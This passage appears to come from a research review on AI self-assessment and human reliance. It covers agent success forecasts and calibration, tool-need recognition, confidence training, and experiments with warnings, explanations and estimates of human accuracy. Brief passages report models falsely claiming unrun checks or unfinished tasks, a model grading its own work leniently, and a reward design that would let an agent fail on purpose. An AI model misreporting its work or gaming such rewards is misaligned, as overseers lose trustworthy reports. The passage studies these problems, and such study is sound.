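Agents that checked on work in progress became more doubtful, but not about the right tasks. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence dropped by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed. A rule that stopped work when confidence fell sharply would have cut off a slightly larger share of the successes than of the failures. Gemini's AUROC, however, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same stretch. The Sonnet models tested by Barkan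 and colleagues grew more confident as they worked, so whether confidence rises or falls seems to depend on the model, the tasks or how researchers ask for the forecast.

### Lower confidence or better information

Looking for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three models. In one case, a fix added a single line to make a book identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance that the fix would work. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would drop the identifier and estimated a 25% chance.

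These models fail most of the time, so any instruction that lowers their confidence will improve their calibration. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show that the reviewers generally found such faults. Kaddour and colleagues separated fault-finding from a general drop in confidence by comparing how far confidence fell on successful and failed fixes.

| Fall in average forecast when looking for bugs | Successful fixes | Failed fixes |
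|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount whether the fix worked or not. Gemini's and Claude's fell further when the fix failed, which suggests that looking for bugs gave them some information. With so few tasks, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

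*Platt scaling* improves GPT's calibration more cheaply than the bug hunt. It fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts with known results, then uses the curve to convert each stated confidence into a more realistic one. When the researchers applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, which cost $0.23 per task, the ECE fell to 0.01. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task and had an ECE of 0.30. An ECE of 0.01 suggests that the researchers fitted the curve at least partly to the 100 tasks they tested it on, since chance alone would usually put the success rate on 100 new tasks a few points away from the forecast.

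Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. An engineer would learn from GPT's corrected forecasts that about two in three fixes will fail, but very little about which ones.

Asking several models didn't help much. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting instructions, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a bias, and all three were overconfident.

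### Knowing when a tool is needed

An agent can often make up for a gap in its knowledge by using a tool such as a search engine, but it has to recognise the gap first. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether 18 models could do this, using 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, for example to get live data. Others, such as translation, required none, and the rest were a mixture.

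The researchers first asked each model which tools a task needed (knowing), then watched which ones it used when free to act (acting). They scored each stage by dividing the number of tools the model's list shared with the correct list by the number of distinct tools across the two lists. A model that picks a weather service and a search engine when the task needs only the weather service scores 1/2. If the task needs no tools, choosing none scores 1 and choosing any scores 0.

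On tasks that required tools, every model scored at least 96% for recognising whether it needed them. A model that classified every task as needing tools would probably also have scored well, so the tasks that required none are a better test of whether a model can tell the two kinds apart. The table shows four models' results on those tasks.

| Tasks that need no tools | Knowing | Acting | Tasks passed |
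|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

Models often used a tool after correctly judging that they didn't need one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on 42% of these tasks. An agent's stated view of its limits may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

Li and colleagues count these tool calls as overuse, but some may have been sensible checks. The label "needs no tools" came from a general rubric about what language models lack, such as live data, rather than from tests of what each model could do unaided. GPT-5 avoided unnecessary tools most often but passed the fewest tasks of the four models (last column). We can't tell from this whether the extra calls helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

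### Training for accurate confidence

Ordinary tests reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered and o4-mini on only 24%.

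OpenAI's proposed remedy, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, is to penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know". If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The same arithmetic gives the 80% break-even point in the CAJA game.

Developers can also reward the confidence figure itself. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of succeeding and states a confidence of *q*. After each attempt, training subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. The average penalty is:

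*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*. If the true chance of success is 30%, the average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%. With the penalty alone, an agent could avoid it entirely by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Adding a reward of 1 for success removes this incentive. An agent that states its true chance then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so raising its chance of success always raises its average score.

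This kind of training needs tasks with clear results. Software tests provide such results, but Kaddour and colleagues point out that many other tasks would need costly human judgements or rough substitutes for them.

Training an agent to predict its own failure also needs a careful test of what the agent has learned. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) trains small Qwen2.5 agents, which carry out household tasks in a text simulation, with a reward based on the Brier score. Before this training, one agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the start of every task in a small trial. In comparisons between different attempts at the same task, the confidence of two untrained agents had an AUROC of 0.65 over all steps. Counting the steps taken so far gave 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other, because successful and failed attempts differ in length. Training could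 therefore raise an agent's AUROC just by teaching it to count steps, which a user could do without asking the agent.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Developers have since replaced the models that Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested, but *Blind Spots* (October 2026) repeats the basic measurement on newer ones. It asked models to forecast their success at two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, and all of them were overconfident on both sets. Forecasts exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one for GLM-5.2, by 22 and 24 for the smaller Tmax-9B, and by 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. The gap was larger on the harder set because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell. The paper concludes that the small models' estimates are too unreliable for deciding when to call in a stronger model.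 Their usefulness for that decision depends more on discrimination (how well they separate tasks the model will complete from tasks it will fail) than on the size of the gap, since a developer can correct a steady bias.

The companies' own reports on the largest commercial models cover related abilities, such as declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that models answer without searching. It ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models decline to answer instead of answering wrongly.

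Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model declined fewer of these questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The change suits only users who lose no more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, so a pathologist would probably have preferred Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 graded work slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had produced it, which matters a little to anyone using it as a reviewer. Anthropic released the model's successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November.

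A related ability is reporting accurately on finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claiming a check that was never run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.1 less often claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't. These improvements help people decide what to check, but a model can report truthfully that it ran no tests and still be wrong about whether its code works.

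Greater ability can also make a model look better calibrated when it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. A model that forecasts a 90% chance of success on every task but solves only 25% of them is overconfident by 65 percentage points. If a later version makes the same forecasts and solves 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is still 0.5. A shrinking gap between forecasts and results is therefore weak evidence that newer models predict their own failures better, unless their AUROC has also risen.

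## How warnings, confidence scores and explanations change reliance

A machine's estimate of its own limits helps a team only if it changes what the person does. The person may receive it as a number, a hedged sentence, a list of known weaknesses or an explanation to check. Researchers need to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones to find out whether the estimate makes people more selective or just more cautious.

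### A robot's report before it sets off

Conlon and colleagues asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Before some tasks, participants read the robot's report of its own confidence, such as "good" or "very bad". One group's reports came from simulations of the task, while another group's were labels the software picked at random.

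Teams failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with none. They also aborted more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks that people gave up. The scoring encouraged aborting, since participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for failing but only 3 for aborting. They also lost 0.1 for each move by hand, so driving the full width of the grid, which took 30 moves, lost them as many points as aborting. Letting the robot drive was better than aborting only if its chance of success was above 40%.

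The effect was also smaller than reported. Conlon and colleagues give a Cramér's V of 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but their test result for 904 tasks implies about 0.15. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several.

Reported trust rose slightly with accurate reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Conlon and colleagues suspect that people rated the robot's driving and ignored its self-assessment. Good calibration also might not raise average trust, because a report of "very bad" should lower trust, a report of "very good" should raise it, and these changes can cancel out over a mixture of tasks.

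Behaviour showed a clearer effect. The researchers measured who held control with a *control proportion*:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The control score is the number of moves the robot makes minus the number the person makes, divided by the total. It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. With 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the person, it is 20/40 = 0.5. People took more control after reports of "bad" or "very bad" than after "good" or "very good", though they still sometimes let the robot drive after a poor report.

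People tended to follow the robot's reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot with poor self-assessment could therefore lead its partner to take over at the wrong times. The experiment doesn't show how much harm this does, because its tests of failure and trust excluded the random reports. Random reports might even have reduced failures, since any warning could prompt people to abort.

### Confidence as a number

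In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), online workers labelled 50 beer reviews as positive or negative with the help of an AI that showed its suggestion and a calibrated confidence score. They got 89% right, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Human-AI teams also outperformed both on book reviews and on questions from a law school admission test.

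A simple rule would produce the same score on the 50 beer reviews. The AI got 24 of the 25 reviews right when its confidence was above about 89%, and only 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted its answers on the high-confidence reviews and judged the rest with 82% accuracy would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. But every group that had the AI's suggestions also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing the confidence scores.

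Better-calibrated confidence scores do not always lead to better decisions. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe two studies of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the AI's scores were skewed towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Cao and colleagues found that showing confidence scores helped, but calibrating them made no difference.

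Correcting a confidence score changes a person's decision only if the score crosses the threshold at which they switch between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer. Lowering a score from 95% to 85% makes no difference to someone who accepts anything above 75%.

People also weigh an AI's confidence score against their own opinion, which may itself be badly calibrated. Suppose a person is 85% sure that the answer to a question is "no" and a well-calibrated AI is 80% sure it is "yes". If the person averages the two, they put the chance of "yes" at (15 + 80)/2 = 47.5% and stay with "no". That is a mistake if people who feel 85% sure are right only 60% of the time. An AI that exaggerated its confidence to 95% would offset the person's overconfidence, raising the average to 55% and changing their answer to "yes".

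Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that any fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts from two or more predictors can do worse than the least accurate predictor. The only exceptions are trivial rules, such as always following the same predictor.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that using confidence scores sensibly doesn't always lead to the best possible decisions, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a rational person who would say "yes" at given levels of their own and the machine's confidence would also say "yes" if either or both were higher, but the best decisions sometimes break this rule.

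Suppose a doctor and a machine assess 200 patients for an infection. The machine reports a 40% chance of infection for half of them and 60% for the other half, while the doctor judges each patient either unlikely or likely to be infected. The table shows how many patients in each group are infected.

| | Machine reports 40% | Machine reports 60% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks infection unlikely | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 100 |
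| Doctor thinks infection likely | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 55 of 100 |
| All patients | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The bottom row shows that the machine is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's opinion is also informative, because infection is more common among the patients she suspects are infected. But infection is less likely when both flag a patient than when only one does. This could happen if a common drug affects both the blood test the machine uses and the patient's appearance, so that the two warning signs together point to the drug.

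The doctor's best policy under the rule of rationality is to diagnose an infection whenever she or the machine suspects one. She is then right about 45 + 35 + 40 + 20 = 140 patients. To be right about 150, she would have to do something few people would think of: when she suspects an infection herself, diagnose it if the machine reports 40% and rule it out if the machine reports 60%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the machine's confidence *human-aligned* if this kind of reversal does not occur. Developers can achieve this by calibrating the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the machine would report 10% or 80% for patients the doctor doesn't suspect are infected and 70% or 40% for those she does. She could then diagnose infection whenever the figure is above 50% and be right about 150 patients. The machine needs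 the doctor's opinion before it reports a figure, and developers need past cases with her opinions recorded. Because the figure already includes her judgement, she has no reason to adjust it unless she learns something new.

The researchers tested the idea on existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's advice. Alignment was best for the photographs, the only task on which people with advice did better than the AI alone. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

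In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with an experiment on 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' own by biasing which cards players saw.

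When a player's first guess was wrong, better alignment raised the chance of a good final guess by at least 15 percentage points. But the biased cards also changed how often players were initially misled, so the researchers compared players with similar first guesses. The groups may still have differed in how hard the mistakes were to correct.

A fourth group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to fit players' own. This comparison is a better test of the remedy, and it showed a gain of only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when players' first guesses were right and weak when those guesses were wrong. Recalibration had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough version might do better.

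### Doubt in words

Language models usually answer in sentences, and people have to judge the model's confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments with the models' internal probabilities. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. For multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were also much too high.

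Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound so sure: developers train them on the answers people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed ones; and a model that has stated an answer may go on to produce text that supports it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

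As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers showed people every wording at every level of model confidence, and got this result by keeping only the judgements where the two matched. Nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take "I am not sure" more seriously.

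Decisions did not improve, however. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but did not know the right ones. Learners in the exam experiment by Mozannar and colleagues had the same difficulty.

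### Limitations stated in advance

A developer can also describe a system's limits once, before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave each person in a representative sample of 418 UK adults one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

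Participants then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the limitation changed how people rated individual predictions. It also changed how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, but only on some of the six measures. General trust in the system did not change significantly once the researchers allowed for prior differences between participants. Seeing good or bad examples made little difference.

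The disclosure had little chance of making people more selective, because they learned from it that the system was fragile but not which lesions it got wrong. The guidelines that Stringham and colleagues studied, by contrast, identify the kinds of question on which a model fails.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust in individual predictions was from the AI's performance, and the introduction explained a further 3%. But much of the 31% may come from how this distance was measured, because the AI's accuracy differed between the sets. Someone who gave every prediction 70% would be close to the AI's accuracy on one set and far from it on another without having learned anything. General trust showed the same pattern, with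 the set explaining only 0.2% of the variation in trust itself but 12% of the variation in its distance from the AI's performance.

Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had only the scores and pictures to judge them by. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether experience with feedback would have helped. Players of the CAJA game, who found out after every choice whether the AI was right, did learn where it failed.

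### Explanations and sources

In the beer review experiment, explanations that highlighted the words supporting the AI's suggestion brought no significant improvement over showing its confidence alone, and neither did explanations written by a researcher. Explanations should in principle help people catch mistakes, because a bad argument can reveal a wrong answer. But on the beer reviews and the law school questions, they made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so people did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

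The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and that seeing obvious errors taught people to rely on it less.

An *adaptive* explanation gave the case for the AI's suggestion when the AI's confidence was high and the case for both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves after rejecting the AI's, and to catch the rare mistakes it made with high confidence.

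*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth checking. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

Explanations could lead people to check an AI's answers more often by making checking easier. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and accepting a wrong answer costs 20 cents. Checking every answer then saves at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents per answer. If checking takes 6 cents' worth of effort, people do best to accept everything. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces the effort to 2 cents, or if the cost of a mistake doubles.

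This helps reconcile the two sets of results. Checking whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall is easier than finding a route. Highlighting a few words in a review saves much less effort, because the reader still has to read the rest to know whether those words are typical. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can still make an answer more persuasive.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with sources (links that people can open to check an answer). Each of 308 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional language model that was right half the time. The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as the model. The last two show how accurate people's answers would be if they behaved the same way with a model that was right 50%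 or 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy with a 50% model | Accuracy with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations led them to accept more of both, which could still improve results if the model is usually right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations would help more than sources. The figures in the 90% column depend on people treating right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, which is uncertain. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants with no other information accepted wrong answers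 more often than right ones.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected the model's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Others said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, which could be harmful if the links were irrelevant or invented. The researchers found that the links in this experiment were real and relevant.

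Some explanations contained contradictions. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it also put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were easy to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account requires, yet people still accepted most of the answers. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and they concerned different questions from the rest, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

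### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can make people think for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that making people commit to their own answer first reduces overreliance and can improve the team's results, even when the AI also gives explanations.

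A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer can use disagreement as a warning. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right. On the other 32%, each is right half the time, so the person can spend extra effort on those questions. Someone who sees the AI's answer first and is swayed by it loses much of this information.

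The benefit shrinks if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because they will then agree on more wrong answers. The person also has to do the whole task every time, which removes much of the reason for using an AI. Forcing people to answer first therefore suits decisions where avoiding a mistake matters much more than saving time. The person's first answer could also serve as the human opinion required to produce human-aligned confidence.

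### False alarms and ignored warnings

A system's warnings about doubtful answers are limited by how well it can judge its own accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions, language models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold over half of its right ones.

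If the model gave those answers with a warning instead of withholding them, users would see a warning on about 60% of all answers, and 62% of the warnings would be false. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. Suppose half of the right answers, 375, carry no warning. To keep the error rate among answers without a warning at 5%, only about 20 of them can be wrong. The other 230 wrong answers and 375 right ones all carry a warning.

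A more accurate model can make this worse. The table compares two models, one wrong 25% of the time and the other 5%, with a warning that appears on 80% of each model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Wrong 25% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 200 | 40 |
| Right answers with a warning | 225 | 285 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 53% | 88% |
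| Share of answers without a warning that are right | 91% | 99% |

Parasuraman and Riley described this problem for alarms that warn of rare dangers. A user who starts to ignore the second model's warnings may be acting sensibly, because 88% of the answers it flags are right, which is above the CAJA game's break-even point of 80%. Only 53% of the answers the first model flags are right, so users should heed its warnings. If a mistake could injure a patient, even the second model's warnings would be worth checking, but a user who has seen seven false alarms for every real one may no longer check them.

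Developers can reduce false alarms by warning only when confidence is very low, but the warnings will then miss more mistakes. People may also assume that an answer without a warning is safe, though with the first model, 9% of those answers are wrong.

Experiments have been too short to show how quickly people stop paying attention. Participants spent about 13 minutes on the beer and book reviews, 15 on the questions in Kim and colleagues' study and 34 on the skin lesions. A daily user may see more false alarms in a week than these participants saw messages in total. A system could avoid some false alarms by not warning people when they are likely to get the case right anyway, but it would need an estimate of each person's accuracy.

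## How a machine estimates whether a person will get a case right

To decide when to warn or advise a person, a system needs the probability that they would get the case right without help. A doctor's average accuracy is too coarse, because she may be excellent at recognising harmless moles but poor at recognising melanomas. Her accuracy with an AI's advice is a different quantity. *When not to help* (2025) models the chance of a right decision without advice as depending only on the task, while the chance with advice also depends on whether the person follows that advice.

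### Error rates by type of case

A *confusion matrix* records how often a person gives each answer for each true answer. This one describes an imaginary doctor.

| True diagnosis | Doctor answers "harmless" | Doctor answers "melanoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 10% |
| Melanoma | 40% | 60% |

The true diagnosis of a new mole is unknown, so the machine averages the doctor's accuracy on each type of mole, weighted by the probability it gives that type. If she is right about 60% of melanomas and 90% of other moles, and the machine gives a 70% chance of melanoma, it estimates her chance of being right as 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 69%. If it gives a 5% chance of melanoma, the estimate is 88.5%.

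This calculation assumes that the doctor is as accurate on melanomas that are hard for the machine as on those that are easy for it. If the same melanomas are hard for both, the estimate will be too high on the cases where her help is most needed. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) made a similar assumption in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* and found that it held fairly well on two sets of photographs.

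A matrix for 16 types of image has 256 entries, far more than a few past answers can fill. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start by guessing that the person is about as accurate as the classifier, and adjust the guess as answers come in. This works like adding imaginary cases to the person's record. If the guess counts as ten imaginary melanomas, eight of them diagnosed correctly, and the doctor then diagnoses one of two real melanomas correctly, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%, rather than 50%.

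The researchers used such matrices to combine people's labels with a classifier's probabilities. On one set of photographs, people got 10.0% wrong, the classifier 11.1% and the combination 6.6%. Ten labelled images were enough to fit the method, but there were 16 types of image, so at least six types had no example and much of the matrix must still have been the starting guess. The matrix also describes a typical worker rather than a particular person, because the researchers picked each image's human label at random from those of several workers.

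*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes using only the part of the matrix that covers the answers still in doubt. If conformal prediction has narrowed an image down to "cyclist" or "pedestrian", only the person's record of telling those two apart matters. But this leaves even fewer past cases. With five cases, a person's measured accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, so several people will often tie.

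### Ability and difficulty

*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, give each person an ability and each case a difficulty. In the simplest version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

*AUDITA* (2026), a comparison of people and AI on questions about audio, explains that difficulty is the ability needed for a 50% chance of success. The table applies the formula to two people.

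| | Easy case (difficulty −1) | Medium case (0) | Hard case (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |

Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of who got which cases right. For someone who got two of three medium cases right, the best-fitting ability is ln 2, or 0.69, which gives a two-thirds chance of getting such a case right. Someone who got two of three hard cases right has the same raw score but an ability of 2.69.

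Three answers are very weak evidence, however. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the standard error of an ability estimate, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information in the answers. In this simple model, each answer contributes P(1 − P), so three answers with P = 2/3 contribute 0.67 and the standard error is 1.22. Within one standard error of the estimated ability of 0.69, the person's chance of getting a medium case right ranges from 37% to 87%. With 50 answers at the same success rate, the range would be 60% to 73%.

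If a person gets all three cases right, the best-fitting estimate of their ability is infinite, which would mean they never fail. *Partial pooling* prevents this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group's average, more strongly when that person has answered fewer questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used this method to analyse 667 people's answers to 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Most people answered only three questions alone, so the paper draws conclusions about the whole group but not about individuals.

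The simple model predicts that a person with higher ability is more likely to be right on any given case. It can't represent a doctor who is weaker than a colleague overall but better at recognising one rare disease. Developers could estimate a separate ability for each kind of case, but they would need enough of the person's answers on each kind. No one has answered a new case yet, so the machine has to predict its difficulty from its features.

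### Predicting a person's answers

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated people's accuracy by first predicting what they would answer. The task was to judge from five facts, such as age, occupation and years of education, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

1. The person judges 20 cases alone.
2. Software fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into if-then rules.
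3. The person changes any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For a new case, the software finds ten similar cases with known incomes, uses the rules to predict the person's answer to each, and checks how many of those answers would be right.

Less similar cases count for less. A case at distance *d* from the new one gets a weight of *w* = 2/(2 + *d*), and the remaining 1 − *w* goes to a 50% guess. If all ten cases are at distance 2, *w* is 0.5, so each predicted right answer counts as 75% and each predicted wrong one as 25%. With eight right and two wrong, the estimate is 65%. The method needs only 20 answers because the person never has to judge these ten cases.

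In a test with 30 people, the rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their answers to 20 new cases. People working alone get about 72% of these cases right, so always predicting the correct answer would have done only about 9 percentage points worse. The changes people made to their rules brought no significant improvement.

People's estimated accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.48, so the estimates accounted for about 23% of the variation in accuracy between people. A more relevant test used cases that either the person or the AI got right, but not both. Choosing whichever of the two had the higher estimated accuracy gave the right answer 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

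Another approach is to train one network on many people's decisions, so that it needs only a few from each new person. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tested this in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, with as few as 20 labelled images per expert. The experts were simulated, and each was always right on some classes of image and always wrong on the others, so two examples of each class were enough to show which classes an expert got right. Real people are harder to assess, because someone who gets 60% of a class right has a 36% chance of getting both examples right and appearing to be perfect on that class.

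### Using the estimate to shape advice

Ma and colleagues then tested whether such estimates help people use advice. The 289 participants first judged 20 incomes alone and checked their rules. They then judged 20 more, most of them with help from an AI that was 70% accurate.

| Help with the last 20 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, with estimates for both the person and the AI | 75.8% |
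| AI's answer, but only after the person's own if the person's estimate was higher | 76.7% |
| AI's explanation, with its answer hidden if the person's estimate was higher | 75.4% |

All three uses of the estimate led to more right answers than showing the AI's confidence, but the improvement was significant only when people had to answer first (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for each of the others). Those people got about one more answer in 20 right. People who had to answer first or couldn't see the AI's answer accepted fewer of its wrong answers, and none of the three groups accepted significantly fewer of its right ones.

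The estimate may not account for the whole gain, because answering before seeing advice can reduce overreliance by itself. No group answered first on every case, or on cases chosen at random, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Showing people the estimates avoids this problem, but the evidence for a gain is weaker. About a quarter of the people who saw the estimates said they ignored them, and one objected that "the AI did not actually know about me".

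### Memory limits and biased beliefs

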